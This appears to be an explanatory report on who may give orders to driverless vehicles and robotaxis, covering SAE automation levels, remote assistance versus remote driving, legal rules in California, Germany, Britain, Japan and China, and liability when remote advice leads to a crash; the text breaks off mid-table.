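# Who may give orders to an autonomous vehicle, and when it may refuse

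## The parties who can direct a driverless vehicle and the kinds of order they give

A driverless vehicle is a road vehicle whose software does all the driving on a trip, with nobody on board who must be ready to take over. The best-known kind is the robotaxi, which carries paying passengers around a city as part of a company's fleet. In an ordinary taxi, the driver hears instructions from passengers, dispatchers and police officers and decides how to respond. A robotaxi has no driver to do this, so engineers, companies and lawmakers must decide beforehand whose instructions it follows and whose take priority when they conflict.

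A driverless vehicle can receive conflicting orders from several people who each have a decent claim to direct it. Suppose two police cars stand across the road ahead of a robotaxi at night, and an officer is signalling traffic to turn round. The software finds no safe route, so the vehicle stops and sends a request to a remote worker at the company. She sees what seems to be room on the left in the camera feed and marks a path through. The passenger, who is two hundred metres from home, presses the button to end the ride and wants to get out right there, in a live traffic lane.

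The scene is invented, but most of its elements come from real events. Woodard (2026), in *Waymo Encounters Police Blockade And Speeds Right By*, described a video from San Francisco in which a Waymo robotaxi tried to get around police cars performing a traffic break, a manoeuvre in which officers hold back the traffic behind them. Neuman (2026), in *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns*, reported that two 15-year-olds in San Mateo, California, were allegedly drinking and shooting toy guns from a Waymo when the company disabled the car and alerted police. According to Police1's *Waymo calls cops on passengers, delivers them to Calif. police* (2026), the car contacted the police and then waited in a parking lot until they came. Anyone writing rules would have to resolve this small discrepancy, because "the Waymo called" could mean the software, a remote worker or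 a manager, who have different powers.

### Cars with a fallback driver and cars without one

Most of the vocabulary comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard better known as J3016. It sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. Up to Level 2, a human drives with help. From Level 3 up, an automated driving system (ADS), the combined hardware and software, performs the entire dynamic driving task while engaged. That task is the moment-to-moment work of driving, such as steering, braking, watching the road, planning manoeuvres and signalling, but not choosing the destination or stops along the way.

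An ADS at Level 3 or 4 does this only inside its operational design domain, the conditions its makers designed it for. A domain can be very narrow. SAE International gives the example of a vehicle that works only on a particular military base, in daylight, at up to 25 miles per hour.

The boundary between Level 3 and Level 4 matters most for the question of who gives orders, because it determines who performs the "fallback" when something breaks or the vehicle reaches the edge of its domain. The fallback is either taking over the driving or bringing the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. At Level 3, a human called the fallback-ready user performs it. The ADS alerts that person to act and keeps driving for at least several seconds. At Level 4, the ADS performs the fallback itself and everyone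 on board is a passenger. Level 5 is the same, but without the limits of a domain.

(A minimal risk condition need not be a good place to be. It can be a hard shoulder or the company's depot, but a halt in the middle of the lane also qualifies.)

The difference changes who or what receives a police order. SAE International gives the example of emergency responders directing traffic off a freeway after a serious crash. A Level 3 car alerts its user, who takes the wheel and follows the responders' directions, so the order still goes from one human to another. A Level 4 robotaxi has no such user, so the responders' signals have to reach the ADS or a person working remotely.

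The level of automation also changes what an occupant can insist on. A Level 3 ADS hands over the driving as soon as the user requests it. A Level 4 ADS may delay. In a tight curve, it can wait until the user's steering shows that they are really driving again, and in a close-packed convoy, it can leave the convoy first. Some vehicles have no controls for a human driver, and their occupants may have only an emergency stop lever. J3016 describes these arrangements but contains no rule about who *ought* to prevail, and SAE International states that its levels are technical rather than legal.

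### Where to go, which manoeuvre, how hard to brake

J3016 divides driving using a scheme that the researcher J. A. Michon published in 1985, and the same scheme works well for classifying orders.

A strategic order, such as "Take me to the airport", settles whether, when and where to travel, and by what route. A tactical order, such as "Change lanes and pass that bus", picks a manoeuvre in traffic. An operational order, such as pressing the brake hard when a child runs out, controls steering and braking from one instant to the next. Speech is too slow for operational orders, so people give them through a wheel, pedal or joystick, and how well they can see the road at that instant limits how good those orders can be.

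The dynamic driving task includes the tactical and operational parts of driving but not the strategic part. An ADS can therefore do all the driving without choosing where the car goes. In a robotaxi fleet, software may well choose routes and even destinations, but SAE International treats that as serving the purposes of whoever dispatches the fleet.

The boundaries between these kinds of order are less clear in practice than in the definitions. If a passenger says "pull over" and means "end my trip at the next safe place", the order is strategic and leaves the manoeuvre to the ADS. If the passenger means "here, now", the order also covers tactical decisions, and perhaps the braking. A sensible test is how much the order leaves for the ADS to work out.

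Remote assistance is harder to classify. SAE International's examples include a person who supplies a new path around unexpected roadworks, and one who looks through the cameras at an object in the lane, recognises an empty bag, and instructs the vehicle to proceed. But planning manoeuvres and classifying objects are both parts of the dynamic driving task, which the ADS is supposed to perform alone. *Taxonomy and Survey on Remote Human Input Systems for Driving Automation Systems* (Bogdoll, Orf and colleagues, 2021) points out that, on a strict reading, a remote assistant may recognise the bag but may not pass that classification to the ADS. The paper calls it unclear where systems that supply such information belong, but places them at Levels 4 and 5. A practical test is who checks the result. If the ADS still watches the road and can brake for a pedestrian on the path the human drew, the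 human has given advice or a new goal, and has not driven.

### Who the parties are

| Party | Where they are | A typical order | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger | In the vehicle | "Drop me at the side entrance instead" | Strategic |
| Owner or lessee | Anywhere | "Collect my family from the airport" | Strategic |
| Fleet dispatcher | Operations centre | "Leave service and return to the depot" | Strategic |
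| Remote assistant | Operations centre | "Go round the roadworks by this path" | Tactical, as advice or a new goal |
| Remote driver | Usually far away, sometimes close by | Direct steering and braking | Operational and tactical |
| Emergency official | At the scene or in a dispatch room | "Turn round"; "keep out of these streets" | Tactical or strategic |
| Bystander | On or near the road | A wave to go ahead | Tactical, with no power behind it |
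| ADS | In the vehicle | Braking for a pedestrian | Tactical and operational |

The remote assistant and the remote driver are the pair that people mix up most easily. A remote driver performs some or all of the driving in real time and, in J3016, has the authority to overrule the ADS on steering and speed. A remote assistant does neither. Distance has nothing to do with it: someone in the back seat who moves the car into a parking space by holding down a button on the key fob counts as a remote driver. (California's rules of April 2026 follow J3016 closely on both roles.)

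Job titles are a poor guide to how much control a person has over the vehicle. Bogdoll and colleagues found "fleet response", "teleassist", "mobility manager" and many other names in use, and their own term, "remote operator", covers both people who can steer and people who cannot. SAE International avoids the word "teleoperation" because writers use it so inconsistently. Anyone judging a company's scheme needs to know whether the person can steer, whatever their title.

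SAE International allows the same person to assist vehicles and to dispatch them, but choosing a destination counts as dispatching even when a remote assistant does it. A person's powers therefore have to depend on the role they are acting in.

Passengers probably have less power over the vehicle than most of them assume. *Order to Adopt*, the text of the California Department of Motor Vehicles' new rules, lets a passenger summon a vehicle and enter a destination, but the passenger does not engage the technology, monitor the vehicle or drive it. The rules define the "end user" as a registered owner or lessee other than the manufacturer. An owner who sends an empty car to the airport is doing what a fleet dispatcher does. The definitions don't settle whether the relatives it picks up there may redirect it to a restaurant.

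People outside the vehicle can also give it orders, but J3016 has no role for a police officer. If an officer announces over a loudspeaker that drivers should ignore a stop sign, SAE International treats the officer as someone who creates conditions that the ADS senses, just as it treats another driver who flashes the headlamps to invite overtaking. This is reasonable as engineering, since both reach the vehicle as sights and sounds, but they differ greatly in law. A driverless vehicle has to tell an officer's raised hand from a bystander's and give the two very different weight, and J3016 gives no guidance on either step. Officials can also give orders remotely. California counts emergency dispatchers among these officials, and an official's message to keep out of an area goes to the manufacturer, which must then direct its fleet.

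### The four powers inside "override"

An override is an order that replaces a decision made by the vehicle or another person. The term covers four powers that a careful scheme would assign separately.

Starting an action means ordering something that nobody had proposed, as a passenger does by naming a destination. Approving means saying yes or no to an existing proposal, as a fleet company does when it authorises each trip, or a remote assistant does when confirming a path that the ADS has worked out. Cancelling withdraws an order before the vehicle has finished carrying it out. Stopping brings the vehicle to a halt, whatever it was doing.

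Starting a manoeuvre takes more knowledge than approving one, because the person has to find a good option rather than judge a single proposal. Every right to cancel needs a default action, because the vehicle still has to do something next. Without one, a passenger who cancels a trip in the middle of a junction would leave the car there.

An order to stop takes the least knowledge to give, which is a good reason to let many parties give it. Passengers can do so with the emergency lever, and California's definition of a remote assistant includes telling the ADS that it needs to fall back to a minimal risk condition. But a stopped vehicle can obstruct others even when it is in little danger itself, as when a robotaxi halts across the exit of a fire station. The right to stop a vehicle also does not include the right to set it moving again. In San Mateo the company disabled the car, and who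 may release a disabled car is a separate decision.

If we sort the orders in the opening scene this way, only the remote worker's and the officer's conflict. The passenger is cancelling a trip, which can wait a minute until the vehicle has turned round and found a kerb. The remote worker is starting a manoeuvre, and the officer is stopping that manoeuvre and starting another.

### Authority, ability, control and responsibility

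Human-factors research, the study of how people and machines work together, distinguishes between authority, ability, control and responsibility. Authority is what someone may do. Ability is having the means to do it, including skill, a view of the situation, working equipment and enough time. Control is shaping what happens by perceiving, choosing and acting. Responsibility is a duty before the event and blame after it. Authority includes two separate permissions, one to control a vehicle and one to decide who controls it.

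The four should fit together in a particular way:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

Each term stands for a share of the task. Nobody should be responsible for more than they have the authority to decide, or have authority over more than they are able to handle. The idea owes much to the researcher Frank Flemisch. *Beyond Levels of Automation* (2024) also calls for this consistency, but uses "capability" instead of "ability". The San Francisco video shows another kind of mismatch, in which the officers had authority over the traffic but briefly had no control over one car.

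Inagaki and Sheridan argue that the popular maxim "the human must have final authority over the automation" is true only in some contexts, because people have limited capabilities and authority is tied to responsibility. The maxim also doesn't specify which human should have final authority when there are several, as with a robotaxi.

Level 3 offers the clearest example of a person who is responsible for taking over the driving but unable to do it. Suppose a driver engages a traffic-jam feature on a freeway and falls asleep. When the traffic clears, the car is outside its operational design domain, and the ADS alerts the driver to take over. Under J3016, the sleeping driver is still the fallback-ready user, because that role depends on the design of the feature and the seat the person occupies, not on whether the person is awake. After a while the ADS disengages. Nobody is then driving the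 car, unless the manufacturer has built in a last resort, in which case the car brakes to a stop in its lane just as the freeway traffic has begun to move.

Staying awake only partly prepares a driver to take over. *Decision-Making in Driver-Automation Shared Control* (Wang, Na and colleagues, 2020) reviews research in which reaction times grew as the level of automation rose, and people who had not been actively driving struggled to regain awareness of the traffic around them. Inagaki and Sheridan have also criticised SAE's definition of Level 3. Flemisch, Abbink and Itoh summarise this criticism as a concern that the definition creates risks for both drivers and manufacturers.

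The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026) describes a man who fell asleep in a robotaxi late at night on his way home from a birthday party and woke to Los Angeles firefighters opening the door to ask if he was all right. Unlike the Level 3 driver, who also fell asleep, he was a passenger with no part in the driving, so the safety of the trip did not depend on his staying awake.

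At Level 4, then, the mismatch shifts from the driver to the remote worker. The remote worker in the opening scene marked a path from a camera feed. If the feed did not show the officer's hand signal, and the company's rules hold her responsible for the path, she is in much the same position as the sleeping driver.

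## What the law lets each party order, and who answers for the result

The robotaxi's location determines whether the remote worker in the opening scene had any right to mark a path past the police cars. California would treat her as an adviser, who needs a driving licence but no permit. In Germany she would be a "technical supervisor", and the vehicle would have to check her path before following it. British law puts most of the duties on the company that runs the service, so her powers would depend largely on that company's licence.

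Liability for a collision is a separate question from who may order the vehicle's path. Someone can be entitled to give an order and still be to blame for giving it, and a company can owe compensation for an order that none of its staff gave.

### California: a permit to drive, a licence to advise

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted its current rules on 28 April 2026. Unlike J3016, they attach legal consequences to the roles of passenger, remote assistant and remote driver.

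The law mostly frees passengers from duties. A passenger has no part in the driving and so needs no driving licence. A passenger also doesn't engage the technology. LegalFina's *Section § 38750* sets out an older statute in California's Vehicle Code that treats whoever engages the technology as the "operator" when the driver's seat is empty. This suggests that the operator of a robotaxi is the company, and that the operator of a privately owned car is probably the owner who sends it out empty.

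A remote driver must meet many more requirements. Under California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, the manufacturer must name each remote driver to the department, which issues an individual permit. The driver must have held a valid licence for three years and have no more than one violation point. Anyone who was at fault in a crash that hurt or killed someone is disqualified, as is anyone convicted of driving under the influence in the past ten years. Test drivers who sit behind the wheel must meet the same conditions.

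A remote assistant needs a valid driving licence and training, and may handle only the types of request for which they are certified. They do not need a permit from the California DMV, which originally proposed one for both roles but dropped the requirement for assistants after objections. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* gives two reasons. The first is that the assistant is not responsible for the dynamic driving task or the fallback, and the vehicle "retains continuous control of the driving function" while the assistant gives guidance. This depends on the claim that assistants never really drive, which is disputed. The second is that these workers may come and go often, so individual permits would burden the industry, but frequent turnover could equally be a reason for more checking.

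Neither job has to be done in California, or even in the United States. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), the DMV has confirmed that a foreign driving licence counts. The briefing also notes that a remote driver of a heavy truck may drive for 11 hours within a 14-hour window, and a California taxi driver may drive for 12 hours in a day before taking a long break, but a remote driver of a robotaxi has no equivalent limit.

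California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* extends the rules on remote staff from test vehicles to commercial service. Under these rules, both kinds of remote worker must be able to immobilise the vehicle and to bring it to a controlled stop in its current path. They must also obey police during a traffic stop, and may not set the vehicle moving again unless an officer directs them to. The wider emergency powers come from a 2024 statute, AB 1777.

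The driver is harder to identify. The rules define a driver as a natural person who drives, or is in actual physical control of, an autonomous vehicle when it is not in autonomous mode. While the ADS is driving, the car has an operator but no driver. A remote driver who steers in real time seems to fit the definition, but the rules name only two modes. In autonomous mode the ADS performs the dynamic driving task, and in conventional mode a person physically in the driver's seat has control. A car that someone is steering from an office is in neither. Its status is even less clear if the remote driver only brakes while the ADS steers, because the definition of a remote driver includes a person who performs only part of the task. A company that uses remote driving would be wise to log exactly when each person took over which controls, because no one can work that out afterwards from the legal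 categories.

The rules also limit what anyone can usefully order. A manufacturer must certify that its ADS is designed to obey the Vehicle Code and local ordinances, except when a departure is necessary to enhance the safety of the occupants or other road users. That exception does not cover an illegal U-turn ordered because a passenger is in a hurry or a remote assistant wants to clear a queue of requests.

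The limits are tighter still for heavy autonomous trucks, which California has only recently allowed on its roads. A remote worker may send a truck on an alternate route only when it has to keep moving for safety, not for a commercial reason. The worker may not rely solely on an ordinary mapping app to choose the route, because such apps don't show which roads are legal for that type of truck. Rules rarely make an order's validity depend on the reason for it, and a company can prove the reason only if its software has the worker record it.

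When a driverless car breaks a traffic law, a police officer can issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer, which must pass it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer saw a clear danger of injury. The notice carries no fixed penalty. Under Public.Law's *Vehicle Code section 38752*, it also creates no presumption that the vehicle is unsafe, and the manufacturer may contest it. The DMV's main power over manufacturers is its control of their permits. Before 2026, its only formal sanctions were to suspend or revoke a permit, and it had used them against only two manufacturers, Pony.ai and Cruise. It can now cut a company's fleet, hours or area of operation.

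Federal rules cover how manufacturers build vehicles, while the states license drivers, write traffic law and decide most questions of liability. Smith and Wansley note in *Regulating Robotaxis* that American manufacturers certify their own compliance with vehicle standards, while European ones need approval before sale. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, a bill in the House of Representatives, would require manufacturers to write a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is acceptably safe. California already requires one, which must describe what a remote assistant can see and how the company trains that person. A federal safety case could make such facts easier to compare between companies, but it wouldn't by itself decide whether the assistant is a driver.

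### Germany: approving, specifying and switching off

Germany added rules for driverless vehicles to its Road Traffic Act in July 2021, in sections 1d to 1l. The Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport's *German Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2024) summarises two of the choices behind the law as "No driver" and "No remote driving". Germany approves vehicles through one central system, while the federal states and municipalities have a say in where each may operate.

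Each vehicle has a technical supervisor instead of a driver, and the supervisor must be a natural person. The Act defines the supervisor's powers narrowly. For example, if a delivery van blocks the lane and the only way round it crosses a solid white line, the vehicle can't continue without breaking traffic law, so it puts itself in a minimal risk condition. It then proposes a manoeuvre to the supervisor and sends the data needed to judge it. The supervisor evaluates the proposal and either approves it, in which case the vehicle does the driving, or leaves the vehicle where it is.

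The supervisor can also specify a manoeuvre, but the Act requires the vehicle to check it and to refuse if it would endanger people, whether or not they are taking part in traffic. The vehicle must then put itself in a minimal risk condition. The wording of this duty does not cover a manoeuvre that would only scrape an empty parked car, although the vehicle's general duty to avoid harm would presumably still apply.

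Finally, the supervisor can deactivate the vehicle's driving function at any time, and must do so promptly when the vehicle signals that this is necessary. The vehicle then brings itself to a minimal risk condition. Under the German scheme, therefore, the vehicle may refuse an order to start a manoeuvre but not an order to stop.

Under the German scheme, the vehicle plans and executes all the steering itself, and the supervisor only authorises its plan, as the law firm Rödl explained when the scheme was still a proposal. California's remote assistant has a similar role, but two differences matter to anyone writing an authority table. German law requires the vehicle to check a supervisor's manoeuvre, whereas California's definition of an assistant doesn't require this check. The German supervisor's approval can also lift a traffic rule that had stopped the vehicle, so it is legal permission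 as well as advice.

The German Act requires a vehicle that can drive without permanent monitoring by the supervisor. The supervisor must respond when the vehicle alerts them, so one person can look after several vehicles. Summaries of the law sometimes make this role sound like remote driving. CMS's *Autonomous vehicles law and regulation in Germany*, for instance, describes a person who must monitor the vehicle and deactivate it in difficulty. The supervisor must also contact the passengers without delay once a vehicle enters a minimal risk condition. The passengers have no role in approving anything.

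The vehicle's keeper, roughly the person or company that runs it at their own expense, is responsible for the arrangement. The keeper must maintain the vehicle and make sure that somebody performs the supervisor's duties. The keeper must also buy additional liability insurance to cover the supervisor (Library of Congress, 2021). This is a sensible response to the mismatch between responsibility and ability described in the previous section, because a supervisor whose mistake causes a serious injury can't pay for it as an individual.

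A person who steers from a distance comes under different rules. Germany's ordinance on remote driving took effect on 1 December 2025 as a five-year trial. The draft that the European Commission (2024) published in English defines a remote-controlled vehicle as one that a person outside it steers using technical equipment. That person is legally the driver, with a driver's duties. The draft does not change sections 1a to 1k of the Road Traffic Act, so the two schemes remain separate. A technical supervisor who starts steering remotely therefore takes on a different legal role, which requires separate permission.

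### Britain: a user-in-charge, or a licensed operator

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 divides the driver's old responsibilities among up to three parties. Under the Act, a vehicle travels autonomously only if equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention" in the driving. On a plain reading, a car is therefore not travelling autonomously if a company pays someone to watch that single car remotely, ready to brake, even though this may make the car safer.

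The authorised self-driving entity is the company responsible for how the vehicle drives, and will usually be the manufacturer or the software developer. It has to show that it is of good repute and can afford its obligations, and the government can fine it or order it to fix problems. The safety principles under the Act must aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

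If the vehicle may need a human to take over, the person in a position to control it is the user-in-charge. While the automated feature is engaged, that person is immune from prosecution for the way the vehicle drives, such as speeding or running a red light. They keep a driver's other duties, like having a licence and staying sober. The immunity ends if the vehicle signals them to take over and they fail to do so in the time allowed. The vehicle must also be able to deal safely with that failure. The sleeping Level 3 driver described in the previous section would still be at fault in Britain, but the manufacturer could not lawfully rely on that driver waking up.

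A robotaxi has no user-in-charge. A licensed operator is responsible for detecting and responding to problems during the journey, and everyone on board is a passenger. The same company can be both the operator and the authorised self-driving entity. The Act does not list the manoeuvres that an operator's staff may approve or order, but leaves such detail to regulations and licence conditions.

Most of this is not yet in force. The government announced in June 2025 that it aimed to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027, and to allow small commercial pilots from spring 2026 under a separate permit scheme for automated passenger services. A company designing a British authority table can already rely on who holds each duty, but it should expect the detailed rules on remote staff to change.

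### The UN, Japan and China

The UN's planned regulation on automated driving systems covers vehicle approval. A UN working party endorsed the draft in January 2026 and passed it to the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, which was due to vote in June. The draft would require a manufacturer to have an audited safety management system and a safety case, to pass tests, and to report how its vehicles perform on the road. It leaves each country to decide who is the driver and who pays. The older Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires every moving vehicle to have a driver, but an amendment in force since July 2022 accepts an automated system in the driver's place if it complies with national law. Countries can agree on a UN text while disagreeing about what it means. Smith and Wansley describe a 2022 resolution on the need to take account of scientific evidence, which the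 American delegates accepted because they took it to mean that regulation should follow real-world data, while the Europeans accepted it because they took it to mean the reverse.

Since April 2023, Japan has allowed driverless services that hold a permit from the local public safety commission. The company must appoint a supervisor, on board or at a remote site, who doesn't drive but must respond when something goes wrong, for example by calling the emergency services and sending staff to the scene after a crash. China relies heavily on local rules. In Shenzhen, the owner or manager of a car without a driver answers for its traffic violations and crashes, and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer if a defect was the cause. National guidance from December 2023 lets driverless taxis use remote safety staff with the city government's consent, but requires at least one such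 person for every three vehicles. This requirement is much less precise than the German duty to check each manoeuvre, because it limits the remote worker's workload but leaves open what that worker may order.

| Place | Who may drive from outside | Who may advise or approve | Who may stop the vehicle | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Remote driver with a DMV permit | Remote assistant with a driving licence | Either remote role | Manufacturer receives traffic notices; courts decide liability for crashes |
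| Germany | Only a driver under the separate ordinance | Technical supervisor, subject to the vehicle's check | Technical supervisor | Keeper, through insurance; supervisor if at fault; maker for defects |
| Britain | Not settled in the Act itself | Licensed operator's staff, under rules still to come | Licensed operator's staff, under the same rules | Insurer pays first; self-driving entity answers for the driving, operator for oversight |
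| Japan | Not part of the supervisor's role | Supervisor responds to problems | Supervisor, as part of that response | Permit holder for the service; ordinary liability law for crashes |
| China (Shenzhen and national guidance) | Depends on local rules | Remote safety staff | Remote safety staff | Owner or manager first, then the maker for defects |

### Bad advice that ends in a crash

One case illustrates the liability question. A robotaxi stops at roadworks at dusk and sends a request for help. A remote assistant, who works for a contractor in another country, looks at the camera feed, decides that the lane between the cones is open and marks a path. The car follows the path slowly and hits a worker kneeling behind a barrier, whom its own sensors could have detected.

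Yoshida, in *Robotaxi's Million Dollar Question*, put much the same problem to Susanna Gallun, an attorney and transport policy researcher at the University of Texas at Austin. The injured worker could blame the software, the robotaxi company, the assistant or the contractor, and American law gives no clear answer. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told a Senate hearing that its assistants in the Philippines provide an input while the vehicle stays in charge of the dynamic driving task. This is a good argument that the assistant was not the driver, but it is also an admission that the company's own product was driving.

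A court could treat the assistant as an ordinary careless employee. If a reasonable person in her seat would have noticed the barrier and asked for another camera angle, she was negligent, and her employer is liable under the doctrine of *respondeat superior* ("let the master answer"). A jury can understand this without knowing anything about software. But her employer is the contractor, and a company is not normally liable for the negligence of an independent contractor's staff as it is for its own. The injured worker may therefore have to sue a firm on another continent instead of the robotaxi company.

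Some state laws clarify human responsibility, but only for people who drive. In Alabama, Gallun explains, a person who remotely operates a commercial vehicle is its operator for the purposes of traffic and criminal law. Ordinary negligence and even drink-driving law can apply to someone at a desk overseas. The assistant in this case marked a path but never touched the controls, and it is unclear under Alabama's rule whether that counts as operating the vehicle.

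Gallun gives Texas as the opposite example, because the ADS is legally the operator there. The worker therefore can't rely on driver-based liability and depends mainly on product liability, which requires proof that the vehicle had a defective design or that the company failed to give a proper warning. Gallun says that companies prefer to face product liability claims, and the difficulty of proving them explains why. Phil Koopman, an engineer who specialises in the safety of automated vehicles, told Yoshida that such a case requires reverse engineering the software, which is too laborious and expensive to help most individual victims. Bad advice from the assistant makes the case harder still, because the company can argue that its software did what it was designed to do with the path it received. If the assistant wasn't legally driving either, each defendant can blame the other, and the worker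 may recover from neither.

Koopman would instead give the computer driver the same duty of care as a human driver. Software can't pay damages, so its maker would answer for it, much as an employer answers for a chauffeur. The court would then ask whether a careful human driver, in the same place and with the same advice, would have hit the worker. The answer here is fairly clear, because a human driver who follows a bystander's wave into a gap still has to look where they are going, and would be negligent if they didn't, however confidently the bystander waved. The worker would not need to find the faulty line of code or prove who in the control room saw what.

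Gallun objects that negligence law grew up around human conduct. Traffic codes are written for a natural person who makes judgments in real time, and courts have no stable idea of what "reasonable automated driving" is. This objection is strong against a new standard invented for machines, but weaker against Koopman's proposal, which borrows the human standard because courts already know it. The British Act uses a similar benchmark for authorising vehicles, but that test applies to a whole class of vehicles and doesn't decide who was careless in a particular crash.

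A harder objection is that the human standard can be too low. A robotaxi may detect someone in the dark whom no human could have seen. If it hits that person anyway, the victim can recover nothing under a duty equal to a careful human's, but might succeed by claiming that the product was defective. So Koopman's duty works better as an addition to product liability than as a replacement.

It also doesn't cover every kind of bad advice. Suppose the danger is instead soft ground under the temporary lane, which the car's sensors can't detect. A sign warns of it, but the car can't read the sign and the remote assistant misreads it. The car tips over and injures its passenger. A careful driver with only the car's information and the assistant's answer might well have gone ahead too, so arguably the computer driver met its duty and only the assistant was negligent. To protect the passenger, the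 law would also have to make the robotaxi company answer for remote staff who work through a contractor. That seems right to me as policy, if only because the company chose the contractor, wrote the procedures and supplied the screen.

Germany and Britain avoid much of this argument by compensating the victim first. In Germany the keeper is liable for injuries that the vehicle causes in operation, whether or not anyone was at fault. When an autonomous function was driving, this liability is capped at 10 million euros per event for deaths and injuries. Both the worker and the passenger could claim from the keeper's insurer without proving anything about the advice. The supervisor's mistake and the vehicle's duty to refuse matter afterwards, when the insurers and companies divide the bill. If the vehicle followed advice to make a dangerous manoeuvre when its sensors showed a person in the way,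 it failed to do what the Road Traffic Act requires, which is strong evidence against the maker.

In Britain, a 2018 Act makes the insurer pay when an automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, and the insurer can then recover the money from whoever was responsible. An assistant's advice shouldn't change this if the vehicle was still driving itself. If a remote worker had taken over the steering, the claim would be an ordinary one against a negligent driver and that driver's insurer.

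Paying victims before settling who is to blame is kinder to them, but the companies still need evidence to settle it later. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, partly addresses Koopman's complaint about cost. It treats software as a product, and it lets courts presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Courts can also order companies to disclose evidence. In the roadworks case, the useful evidence would be the images the assistant saw, the path she marked, the time of each step, and whether the vehicle checked the path before it moved. The robotaxi company is best placed to keep these records.

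## Deciding what a remote worker may do

A company that runs driverless vehicles has to decide how much control its remote staff have over them. At the lowest level, the worker answers a question, such as whether a traffic light is working. At the next level, the worker approves or rejects a plan made by the ADS. Above that, the worker draws a path for the vehicle, changes its destination, or moves it a short distance forward or back. At the highest level, the worker drives the vehicle remotely.

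Each higher rung generally leaves less for the ADS to work out. Changing the destination doesn't fit this pattern well, because J3016 treats it as dispatching and it takes no driving skill. It still belongs on a high rung, because a passenger loses more when the car sets off for another part of town than when it goes round a traffic cone. Under the French rules that the transport directorate DGITM (2024) describes, changing a route or a stopping point remotely counts as an intervention, and only an authorised person with a driving licence for that category of vehicle may do it.

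*Remote Assistance or Remote Driving* (2025) proposes a sensible way to choose between the rungs. A company lists the situations in its operational design domain that the ADS can't handle alone, and works out what kind of help would resolve each one. It can then give its staff the lowest rung that is enough to resolve them. The company needs to revise the list regularly because the software changes. At the robotaxi company Motional, unusual static obstacles accounted for about 90% of remote interactions in 2022, but only about 6% by early 2026.

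### Where seven companies put their staff

The Motional figures come from an inquiry by US senator Edward Markey, who sent seven companies 14 questions about their remote staff on 3 February 2026. All seven replied by the end of March. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, replied that its remote staff can give only information or advice (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). The other letters describe a range of powers.

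| Company | Highest rung in its letter | What the staff can do |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Advice, with few details | Add human context, for example about an unusual road closure |
| Nuro | Advice, with few details | Give "limited, structured input" in ambiguous situations |
| May Mobility | Propose a path | Approve the vehicle's own proposals or suggest a route |
| Motional | Propose a path | Approve a plan, draw another, or direct the vehicle to move or stop |
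| Zoox | Propose a path | Assess the scene and suggest a path |
| Waymo | Nudge, never used outside training when it wrote | Answer questions, suggest paths, prompt a stopped car forward at 2 mph |
| Tesla | Drive | Everything on the ladder, with a 10 mph limit on driving |

Six of the seven companies rule out remote driving, some more firmly than others. Aurora and May Mobility have built no connection between the remote worker's desk and the steering, brakes or accelerator. This prevents a careless employee from driving the vehicle and makes it harder for a network intruder to do so. A company that has the connection but forbids its staff to use it depends on their discipline and on its passwords.

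Tesla's staff may advise the vehicle, change its path or destination, lock and unlock its doors, reboot its systems and nudge it. According to Karen Steakley's letter for Tesla, they may also take direct control if every other option has failed. This lets them move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it. They can take over only at 2 mph or less, and can then drive at up to 10 mph. Elsewhere in the letter, Steakley writes that direct input can begin only from a standstill. A specification would have to pick one of these limits, because a car still rolling at 2 mph meets only the first.

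Waymo built its nudging tool for a car that has stopped on a fast road, in the lane beside the shoulder. A specially trained worker in the United States could prompt the car forward at 2 mph for a short distance, at fixed steering angles, until it is out of the lane. In his letter for Waymo, Ryan McNamara presents the tool as an extra safeguard and says the company has never used remote driving. He does not explain whether the ADS could still brake for a person during the move, which matters a good deal in deciding whether the worker is driving.

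The British Standards Institution (BSI) might well still class it as driving. BSI (2023) defines remote driving as performing, from beyond line of sight, any one of steering, braking, releasing a brake, accelerating, or watching the road with a view to immediate safety-critical intervention. Tesla's nudge would probably also qualify. BSI allows a remote assistant to give the vehicle new goals or tasks, so most of the powers ranked below the nudge count as assistance.

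### One request, from trigger to action

Waymo's software normally treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Waymo told the California Public Utilities Commission in a filing that during a blackout the car may also request confirmation that it is safe and appropriate to proceed.

The request goes to an available worker who holds a certificate for that type of question. Waymo's assistants don't monitor particular cars, so this worker has probably never seen the junction and has to understand it from scratch. The ADS keeps control of the car in the meantime, and often the traffic clears or the sensors get a better view. McNamara writes that the ADS resolves the vast majority of requests before anyone answers.

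If the worker's answer arrives in time, the ADS compares it with current sensor data, then goes or waits. The worker returns to the pool. The exchange takes "a matter of seconds" on average.

A request for a path works similarly, but can take several rounds. In one recorded example, a worker suggested a route, but the ADS waited because a cyclist was about to cross that route. Once the road was clear, the car reversed to make space. The worker then proposed rejoining the road, and the car did so.

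The check just before the car moves is there because the worker's answer is always slightly out of date.

### How far the vehicle travels before help arrives

Waymo reports a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds between a vehicle and its US centres, and 250 milliseconds for its centres abroad. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives the same figures and compares them to the blink of an eye. At 65 mph a car travels 4.4 metres in 150 milliseconds and 7.3 metres in 250, so by the time the worker sees the road, the car has moved about a car's length or more.

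For the worker to affect the vehicle, the picture has to travel out, the worker has to think, and the instruction has to travel back:

distance = speed × (delay out + thinking time + delay back)

If the delay is the same in both directions, the distances are as follows.

| Speed | Delay only, US centre | Delay only, centre abroad | With 5 s of thought, US centre | With 5 s of thought, centre abroad |
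|---|---|---|---|---|
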